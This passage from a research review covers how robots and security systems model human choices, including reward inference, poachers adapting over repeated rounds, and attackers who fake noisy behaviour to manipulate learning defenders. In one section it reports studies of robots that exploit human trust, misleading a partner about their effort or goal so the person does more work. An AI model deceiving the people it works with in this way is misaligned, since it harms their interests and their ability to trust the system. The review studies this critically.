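The headline comparison is 0.0040 against 0.0093, a reduction of 57%. But a game with four outcomes has only three free probabilities, since the four must add up to 1, and the most flexible version fits four numbers to them. Zhao and colleagues also scored each model on the data they had fitted it to, so nothing penalizes the extra flexibility. (The model still can't match every pattern. In one game its KL divergence was 0.0261, while the logit equilibrium's was 0.0002.)

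The version with one slack is a fairer comparison, because it fits as many parameters as the logit equilibrium. It was closer to the data in six games, further away in five and equally close in one, which is weak evidence that allowing for correlation helps. Some of the correlation may come from Zhao and colleagues averaging the frequencies over groups. If one group mostly plays up and left while another mostly plays down and right, the average will show a correlation between the two players' choices that exists in neither group.

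They also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5. When AIs played each other, the correlated model had a mean KL divergence of 0.235, compared with 0.243 for the logit equilibrium. Each AI decided once and had no shared signal with its opponent, so the two could not coordinate their choices. The correlated model's small advantage probably comes from its extra fitted parameters.

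Zhao and colleagues calculated the human-AI results by multiplying how often people made each choice by how often the AI models did, without having any person play against an AI. The two sides' choices are therefore independent by construction. The logit equilibrium fitted these results better, at 0.089 against 0.100, as one would expect given that independence. The paper's title presents the work as a model of human-AI interaction, but the model has not yet been tested in an experiment where people and machines can respond to the same cues.

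### How far a wrong model can distort a goal

A robot that mispredicts a person's habit may lose a few encounters, but an agent that uses the wrong model to infer what a person wants can carry the error into everything it does for them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that, for a person who follows the logit rule, a wrong λ only rescales the inferred utilities. A person's repeated mistakes are more serious because they can change how the inferred utilities rank the options.

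Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) showed in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a nearly correct human model does not guarantee a nearly correct inferred goal. They proved this for continuous actions, such as setting the exact angle of a steering wheel. In the worst case, a person's behaviour can be as close as we like to the model in every situation, and the squared error in the inferred goal can still exceed half of the largest error possible.

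The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions that the agent happened to record. For example, an action might be any number from 0 to 1, and the model might treat all of them as equally likely. The person could in fact be a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action in an interval of width 10⁻¹⁵ around the recorded one. The person would still land in that interval only once in a million choices, so the KL divergence is just 0.00002. If people behave in this way only when they have one particular goal, the recorded action is overwhelming evidence for that goal, and an agent with the slightly wrong model will miss it.

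People are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points where a robot took its measurements. Hong and colleagues therefore also proved a reassuring result for smoother behaviour. It requires that the log-probability of each action, as a function of the goal's parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less likely as a reward grows then can't become more likely again later. Under this condition,

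average squared error in the goal ≤ (2 / c) × average KL divergence

For the corridor at λ = 2, with utility gaps between −1 and 1, c is 0.42. A model with a KL divergence of 0.01 could get the gap wrong by up to about 0.22, enough to reverse the sign of a gap of 0.2. At λ = 20, c is almost zero and the bound rules out nothing, because near-perfect choices reveal little about the gap.

The bounds for particular biases are looser still. For people who misjudge how the world responds to their actions, one bound allows a KL divergence of up to 100,000 times the size of the misjudgement, given five actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The experiments are better evidence than these bounds. When people in simulated grids and a moon-landing game overestimated their control or thought only of the near future, errors in the inferred goal grew with the bias, without sudden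 jumps.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, a repeated mistake in one direction. The researchers trained an imitation of the players, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred landing site shrank as the model improved. This is encouraging, but real research does not improve models this steadily, and a new model may fix one bias while getting another wrong.

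A default logit model can also start far from the truth. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with known biases and found that wrongly assuming logit noise harmed the inference of their goals much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far ahead for them to consider. An agent that assumes the logit rule infers that the near reward must be almost as good. An agent that models the short-sightedness avoids this mistake, and some biases even make a person's goals easier to infer.

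*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarizes a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an agent cannot, in general, learn a person's bias and goal together from choices alone. For example, a person who wants the long route makes the same choices as one who wants the short route and always gets it wrong. To tell them apart, the agent needs other information, such as a known goal in some of the training examples, which the 2025 paper's own method uses.

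### When plain noise is good enough

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue against simple noise models in general, saying that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task that a novice can only judge, and a doctor may check an AI's answer more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also change as they get used to the system. Their paper is a research agenda with 18 open questions and no experiments, so it does not show how much an agent would gain from such a model. They concede that simple models make learning tractable and that realistic ones will probably make it harder.

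The main argument for the logit rule is that models built on a few utility weights can learn from limited data and tend to carry over to new settings better than imitation does. Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge this, though they set out to replace the rule. In tasks where the person's possible goals are clear, robots have used the rule to infer someone's goal from a single attempt. A model that is personal, contextual and dynamic has to estimate many more things from the same few observations. In chess, even with tens of thousands of moves to fit, modelling players' thinking time gained less than half a percentage point over the best alternative.

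According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, Skalse and Abate proved in 2022 that a wrong behaviour model almost always leads to the wrong utilities. But even when a person's errors don't follow the logit rule, an agent that assumes it will still identify the best plans with enough data, as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others. The short-sighted walker and the commuter on the long route don't meet this condition, because their most frequent action is a mistake.

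An agent that knows the goal can look for such cases. At λ = 2, the probability of choosing right five times in a row is 1% in the corridor model. One such run among hundreds of walkers means little, but if the same person does it again the next day, the robot should stop treating it as noise.

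## What the models miss when people adapt

A commuter who takes the longer route every day makes the same mistake each time, so an agent that keeps watching can learn the habit. But people also change, and sometimes the agent's own behaviour causes the change. Researchers use *adaptation* to mean several different things. The table gives an example of each, for a person who meets the corridor robot every day.

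| Kind of adaptation | What the person does | What the prediction has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to a visible plan | Goes left because the robot is clearly going right | The robot's current plan |
| Learning from outcomes | Tries the other side after a collision | What happened at earlier meetings |
| Forming expectations | Stops making room because the robot has always waited | What the person believes about the robot |
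| Misleading the agent | Walks erratically for a week so that the robot will keep waiting | How the robot learns |

Quantal response captures how attackers respond to a visible plan, because an attacker's utility in a security game depends on the defender's guarding probabilities. Once λ and the utility weights are fixed, the prediction for a given game changes only when those probabilities do. The model therefore predicts the same behavior from a poacher whom rangers caught yesterday as from one who came home with an animal. Refitting the weights after each round does not solve this, because the new weights describe people's average behavior so far and the model still applies them equally to both poachers.

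### Five rounds of poaching

Most security-game experiments show a person each plan only once. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) brought the same people back for five rounds over several weeks. Online players acted as poachers placing a snare for a hippopotamus in a park of 25 cells. Nine rangers guarded one cell each. Players saw a heat map of the chance of a ranger in each cell, along with the cell's reward and penalty.

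The researchers drew four maps with 96 animals each. One map had most of the animals near the centre, one had most near the edges, and two had them scattered at random. A separate group of 42 to 49 people played each combination of map and planning method, and an average of 38 people per group finished all five rounds. The defender always used maximin in round 1 because there was no data to learn from yet. After each round, the researchers refitted the model and used it to plan the next.

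What happened to a player in one round was linked to what they did in the next. After a successful attack, 75.2% of players attacked a similar cell. After a failed one, 52.45% did. ("Similar" here means close in the chance of a ranger, the number of animals, the penalty and the distance from the poacher's starting point.)

Some of that gap may not come from learning. Players who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often, and they may return to such cells out of that preference. A cleaner test would take players who had attacked the same cell and compare those who happened to meet a ranger with those who did not. More than half of the players stuck with a similar cell even after failing.

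Knowing the last outcome improves the forecast only slightly, despite the gap. If half of all attacks succeed, a forecaster who ignores outcomes will predict that 64% of players attack a similar cell next, with an average log loss of 0.65. Using the outcomes lowers the loss to 0.63.

The effect on the defender was much larger. The table shows round 2 on the map with animals near the edges. The model without adaptation is a version of SUQR, the logit model with a weighted sum as its utility.

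| Planning method | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| SUQR with probability weighting, no adaptation | −5.26 |
| Maximin | −0.18 |
| SHARP, which includes adaptation | −0.10 |

Every model without adaptation did significantly worse than maximin in round 2. On the map with animals near the centre, the SUQR planner overtook maximin from round 3, but it needed all five rounds to make up for its bad start. The Bayesian and robust versions of SUQR never recovered from theirs, and the Bayesian one, which PAWS used, did worst. In a real park a round may last for months, and animals killed in the early rounds are lost even if the model later improves.

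SHARP did significantly better than all the alternatives in every round after the first. But in the round shown above, maximin, which uses no model of the poachers, avoided 98% as much loss as SHARP did. Most of the loss in that round came from relying on a fitted model too early.

### How SHARP uses past outcomes

Kar and colleagues built SHARP by adding a score for past success to the weighted sum. It works as follows:

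1. After each round, calculate a *vulnerability* for each kind of cell: successes minus failures, divided by their total. It runs from −1 to 1.
2. Average the vulnerabilities over the rounds so far. This is the cell's *attractiveness*, A.
3. If players have not faced a certain kind of cell, estimate its vulnerability from the five most similar kinds they have faced, giving the closest ones the most weight.
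4. Use A to adjust the utility, then apply the logit rule.

The adjusted utility is

(1 − dA) × w₁f(x) + (1 + dA) × w₂φ + (1 + dA) × w₃P + (1 − dA) × w₄D

where f(x) is the perceived chance of a ranger, φ the number of animals, P the penalty and D the distance. After successes, the animals count for more, while the rangers and the walk count for less. After failures, the reverse happens. The factor d controls the size of the adjustment.

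In the paper's example, a cell has a 25% chance of a ranger, two animals, a penalty of −1 and a distance of 4, and every attack on it in round 1 succeeded. With d = 0.25, the printed utility rises from −0.29 to 0.855. Recomputing it from the printed weights gives −0.31 and 0.82, which doesn't affect the argument. Under the logit rule, the rise roughly triples the cell's chance of attack relative to a cell whose utility has not changed. If every attack had failed, that relative chance would have fallen to about a third of its earlier value.

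(The fitted weight on the penalty is negative, as is the penalty itself, so a harsher penalty makes a cell more attractive in this model. That looks like an artefact of the fit.)

The discount d is 1/(N − r), where N is the total number of rounds and r is the latest round with data. In a five-round game it rises from 1/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The idea is to trust the scores more as players see a wider range of plans. But rangers do not know how many rounds they will play, and the last step is extreme because, with d = 1 and A = 1, the terms for rangers and distance disappear, as if the poacher no longer noticed guards.

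Kar and colleagues chose this schedule for simplicity and did not fit the size of the adjustment to players' behaviour. Their results are therefore good evidence that some adjustment helps, but much weaker evidence that people adapt by this amount. On the map with animals near the centre, a version with d fixed at 1 beat the model without adaptation but lost to the version with the rising discount, which suggests that both the scores and the discount applied to them helped.

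The extended version of the study, *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), adds an experiment with wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia, and SHARP again did best. The SUQR planner settled on one plan over the rounds, while SHARP kept changing its plan as players succeeded and failed. A reinforcement-learning model also used past results but performed poorly, so learning from feedback was not enough by itself to make a good model.

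### Why more data did not help

When Kar and colleagues first fitted ordinary SUQR to their round 1 data, the weight on guarding was positive (2.876 on one map and 1.435 on another), which, taken literally, means that poachers preferred areas with more rangers.

Suppose there are two identical cells and one ranger. With a weight of 2.876 on ranger coverage, the model predicts that 95% of poachers will choose the cell that always has a ranger over the one that never does. Under the model, the best plan is therefore to guard the same cell every day. Kar and colleagues prove that whenever this weight is positive, the defender's best plan under the model has no randomness. In their park, nine cells would always have a ranger and sixteen never would, so anyone who could see the plan could poach in those sixteen without risk.

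They suspected that the model misread how people perceive probabilities. Players avoided cells with a very high chance of a ranger but readily attacked cells with anything from a very low to a moderate chance. A single weight on the raw probability cannot describe this pattern, so they first passed the probability through a curve:

f(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

One of their fits to round 1 data has δ = 1.2 and γ = 1.6, which gives these values.

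| Actual chance of a ranger | Perceived chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 75% | 87% |
| 90% | 98% |

With the curve included, the weight on guarding became negative, as common sense requires. The curve's shape is surprising because these players underweighted small probabilities, while prospect theory predicts that people overweight them. The extended study found the same shape using a different formula for the curve.

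The problem may also have come from the data. Everyone in round 1 faced a maximin plan, which puts more rangers where there are more animals to lose. In the data, a poacher who wants animals therefore looks much like one who is drawn to rangers. The fitted weights on reward were negative on both maps, which would mean that poachers avoided rewards. The fit probably did not fully separate the effect of reward from the effect of rangers.

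Varied plans would have separated the effects of animals and rangers, but a thousand more players facing the same plan would not, since they would have seen the same pairings of the two. Players saw a wider range of guarding probabilities as the rounds went on, and the SUQR planner improved markedly in rounds 4 and 5. Kar and colleagues conclude that the early models had enough data, but of the wrong kind. A defender could vary the plan to learn faster, though each experiment puts animals at risk.

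### Partners who learn what to expect

In cooperation, the agent may want the person to change. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied a person and a robot who carry a table together and have to turn it either clockwise or anticlockwise. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes their *bounded-memory adaptation model*. In the model, if the two partners try to turn the table in different directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. A parameter α, the person's *adaptability*, measures how willing they are to switch. The person remembers only the robot's last few actions and judges it by those.

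Let α be the chance of switching at each step. Suppose the task lasts ten steps, and the pair earns 3 per step when both turn the table the robot's way, 2 when both turn it the person's way, and 0 when they disagree.

| Robot's approach | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the person | 20 | 20 |
| Insist throughout | 10.5 | 24.0 |

Insisting is worthwhile only if α is above about 0.29. A robot that does not know α can insist for three steps and watch how the person responds. Someone with an α of 0.5 would hold out that long only one time in eight, so if the person is still holding out, the robot should probably give in. A logit model with fixed utilities gives the person the same chance of turning clockwise however long the robot has insisted, so insisting has no value under that model.

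*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarizes the experiments, which also covered passing people in corridors and *shared autonomy*, where a person and a robot jointly control a machine. Teams did better with a robot that reasoned about the person's adaptability than with one that only adapted to the person, and people trusted the two about equally. A robot that ignored the user and always pursued the best goal performed best, but users trusted it less. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, lists 69 participants for the 2016 table-carrying study.

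People also draw conclusions about what a robot wants, and a robot can exploit those conclusions. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) describe a person and a robot setting a table over two turns. Each can bring up to two plates per turn, and both gain 1 for every plate on the table. Carrying n plates takes effort of 0.2 × n² for the robot and 0.25 × n² for the person, who does not know the robot's figure. The robot's best plan depends on how it models the person.

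| Robot's assumption about the person | Plates robot brings | Plates person brings | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the robot's effort | 2, then 2 | None | 2.4 | 4 |
| Can be taught anything | None | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Trusts the robot's actions | 1, then none | None, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trusting person reasons that a second plate adds 1 to the robot's payoff and raises its effort from θ to 4θ, so a straightforward robot would bring both plates if θ were below 1/3. Because the robot brought only one, the person concludes that carrying is hard for it and fetches the rest. But the true θ is 0.2. By bringing one plate, the robot gains 0.4, the person loses 2, and the table ends up one plate short.

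Losey and Sadigh also consider a fully rational person who knows that the robot may be acting to mislead them. The robot still misleads this person if they know almost nothing about it beforehand. If they have good reason to think its effort is low, the trick fails and the robot brings all four plates.

In simulations of a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, the robot that counted on trust began by pulling the table the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person to take over, and both did better overall. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the same robot could do worse than robots with simpler models, because the effort it put into signalling was wasted. It lost less when it assumed that the person learned quickly, because it then signalled less. Losey and Sadigh advise starting from that assumption when in doubt.

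They then asked ten people to balance a pendulum on a screen with a robot's help. One version of the robot deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person involved. People worked harder with this version, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45, even though that was its goal. Participants felt they understood both versions about equally well. Extra involvement may be useful in physical rehabilitation, where too much help is a common problem, but the method works by giving people a false belief.

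Recent studies show people forming expectations outside the laboratory. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), people used a coffee robot that sometimes failed. Of the returning users, 42.86% had seen it skip a step on one visit and reacted at the same moment on the next, when nothing went wrong. "Oh it worked this time," one said. That percentage is three sevenths, so the group was probably small. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a guide robot for three weeks. One participant learned that small corrective movements after a stop meant the robot was looking for a way round an obstacle, and waited for it. Another at first insisted on handling encounters with other people independently, but by the second week was leaving them to the robot in noisy and crowded places.

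A model fitted to the first week would have underestimated how much these users would delegate in the third week. Economists call a general version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. A pattern that held under one policy may break down when the policy changes. Here, the users' behavior could change under the same policy as they got used to it.

Experiments can hide the problem when participants practise beforehand. *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) tested a robot that refined its model of a person's timing and movements over repeated rounds of a painting task. With 32 participants, learning where people moved significantly reduced interference, and learning their timing significantly reduced timing costs. But the participants had first practised until their performance was consistent, usually for five to eight rounds, so the robot was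 modelling people who had already done much of their learning.

### Pretending to be careless

The corridor robot waits for anyone whose λ seems low. Someone who wants the corridor to themselves could choose sides at random for ten passes, and the robot would give way for as long as they kept choosing at random. In a security game, an attacker who uses the same trick can cause the defender large losses.

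*Decoding the Imitation Security Game* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two targets and one guard. Each cell shows the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

| Guard's position | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

Against an honest attacker who best-responds, the defender always guards target 1, and the attacker attacks it anyway. If the attacker first attacks at random, the defender learns λ = 0 and expects half of all attacks to hit target 2, where an unguarded attack would be disastrous, so it moves the guard there permanently. The last row of the table applies the same calculation to a slightly higher λ.

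| Attacker's behaviour | Target guarded | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest best response | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Imitates λ = 0 | 2 | 4.5 | −9.5 |
| Imitates λ = 0.095 | 2 | 7.1 | −14.5 |

At λ = 0.095, the attacker looks just careless enough to keep the guard at target 2, and hits the open target 74% of the time. The defender makes no statistical error. The attacker really does follow the logit rule with the fitted λ, so a goodness-of-fit test would not detect a problem.

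Nguyen and colleagues prove that an attacker never gains from this lie in a zero-sum game. In such a game, the defender's best plan against any λ also minimizes the payoff of an attacker with that λ. The attacker therefore cannot get more by imitating noise than by best-responding to the defender's ordinary safe plan. The danger comes from differences in what the two sides value, which are also the reason for modelling the attacker.

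*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who best-responds but lies about what they want. For example, a defender has one guard for two targets that matter equally to them, while the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. A defender who knows this guards A three quarters of the time and loses 1/4 on average. If the attacker acts as if both targets were worth 1, the defender splits the guard evenly and loses 1/2, while the attacker's payoff doubles from 3/4 to 3/2.

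Gan and colleagues prove that the attacker can always do best by steering the defender to the maximin plan. The defender could have calculated that plan without observing any attacks, so it would have gained nothing from learning.

How much must the attacker know? Nguyen and Yadav (2022), in *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, simulated attackers who chose which λ to imitate. Those who knew exactly what the defender would learn gained 61% over honest play. Those who knew it only to within 0.25 gained nearly as much, with a payoff 4% lower. (The 61% depends on where the utility scale has its zero.)

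Nguyen and Sinha (2023), in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, let the defender relearn after every round. In games with 12 targets and four rounds, manipulation raised the attacker's average payoff per round from 0.03 to 1.03 when the attacker knew that the defender used the expected-value logit model. An attacker who assumed that model still averaged 0.41 when the defender actually used SUQR, and 0.20 when the defender used SHARP. SHARP was designed for people who adapt, but it was also open to manipulation, and the paper proposes no defence. The attacker gained less per round in eight-round games, because deceiving the defender near the end leaves little time to benefit. In the smallest games, an attacker who planned against SHARP did worse than an honest attacker if the defender used the simple logit model.

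The other papers share the idea that the defender should commit in advance to a rule that sets which plan it will use for each thing it might learn. The attacker then chooses what to imitate with that rule in mind. Nguyen and Yadav show that two plans are enough. In their example with three targets and one guard, the defender guards only target 2 if the learned λ is at most 0.25. For any higher λ, it spreads the guard over the targets with probabilities of 34%, 20% and 46%, the plan that gives a precise attacker the least. An attacker who looks random earns 1.0, and one who looks more precise earns at most 0.33, so attacking at random is the better choice. The defender then averages 0.67, more than the 0.44 it would get from the standard plan against an honest, perfect attacker.

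This defence is partly a bribe and partly a threat, and it works well only if the attacker understands the rule. Otherwise the defender has to carry out the threat, which hurts the defender too. Suppose the attacker is an ordinary person with λ = 3 who knows nothing about the rule. The defender responds with the 34/20/46 plan and loses about 0.30 per attack, while a plan made for that person would have gained about 0.27.

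Gan and colleagues compute a rule that keeps the defender's payoff as close as possible to what it would be with an honest attacker. They also propose a simpler rule for ties, in which the defender uses the logit rule to pick one of the tied targets at random rather than always steering the attack to the one that is best for the defender. An attacker who lies then cannot count on a particular outcome. In simulations with randomly generated attackers, the defender lost little by ignoring manipulation. The defender lost much more when attackers could pretend to want exactly the opposite of what the defender wanted, and both rules helped in that case.

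None of these four papers tested people. The attackers they model calculate perfectly, know a good deal about how the defender learns, and keep up the pretence for as long as the game lasts. A poacher is unlikely to do this, especially as one of many, because he would give up good hunting to mislead the rangers while all the other poachers shared the benefit. A single organized attacker who probes the same computer network for months is more likely to do it.

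### Does a lower λ cover adaptation?

A defender of plain noise might reply that the agent can simply assume a lower λ. If people change in ways the model leaves out, the agent should be less sure of its predictions, and a lower λ makes it less sure.

SHARP's example cell can serve as a test. Suppose the poacher chooses between that cell and another with a utility of 0, and that SHARP describes the poacher correctly.

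| Model | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| SHARP | 69% | 19% |
| Fixed weights, λ = 1 | 42% | 42% |
| Fixed weights, λ = 0.5 | 46% | 46% |
| Fixed weights, λ = 0 | 50% | 50% |

Lowering λ makes the forecast slightly more accurate after a success but less accurate after a failure. It cannot improve both because it spreads the forecast out without moving its centre to match the person's changed behaviour. Updating λ online has the same limit.

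Even so, if the robot can wait, a wide forecast keeps it safe while it works out what has changed. A wide forecast is less useful in the table-carrying task, because a robot that thinks its partner is choosing at random has no reason to expect insisting to work. It is harmful against an attacker who imitates a low λ. In the two-target game, a defender who assumes λ = 0 moves the guard to target 2 even before the attacker tries to deceive them.

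The agent can sometimes ignore adaptation without much harm. If half of the poachers who tried the example cell succeeded and half failed, and each responded to their own result as in the table, 44% of them would choose it next time, close to the fixed model's prediction of 42%. The changes nearly cancel out across the group, although the forecast for each poacher is poor. They stop cancelling when most people have had the same experience, which in a security game depends largely on the defender's plan. Poachers mostly succeed in cells with few guards, so the fixed model will tend to underestimate the next round of attacks there.
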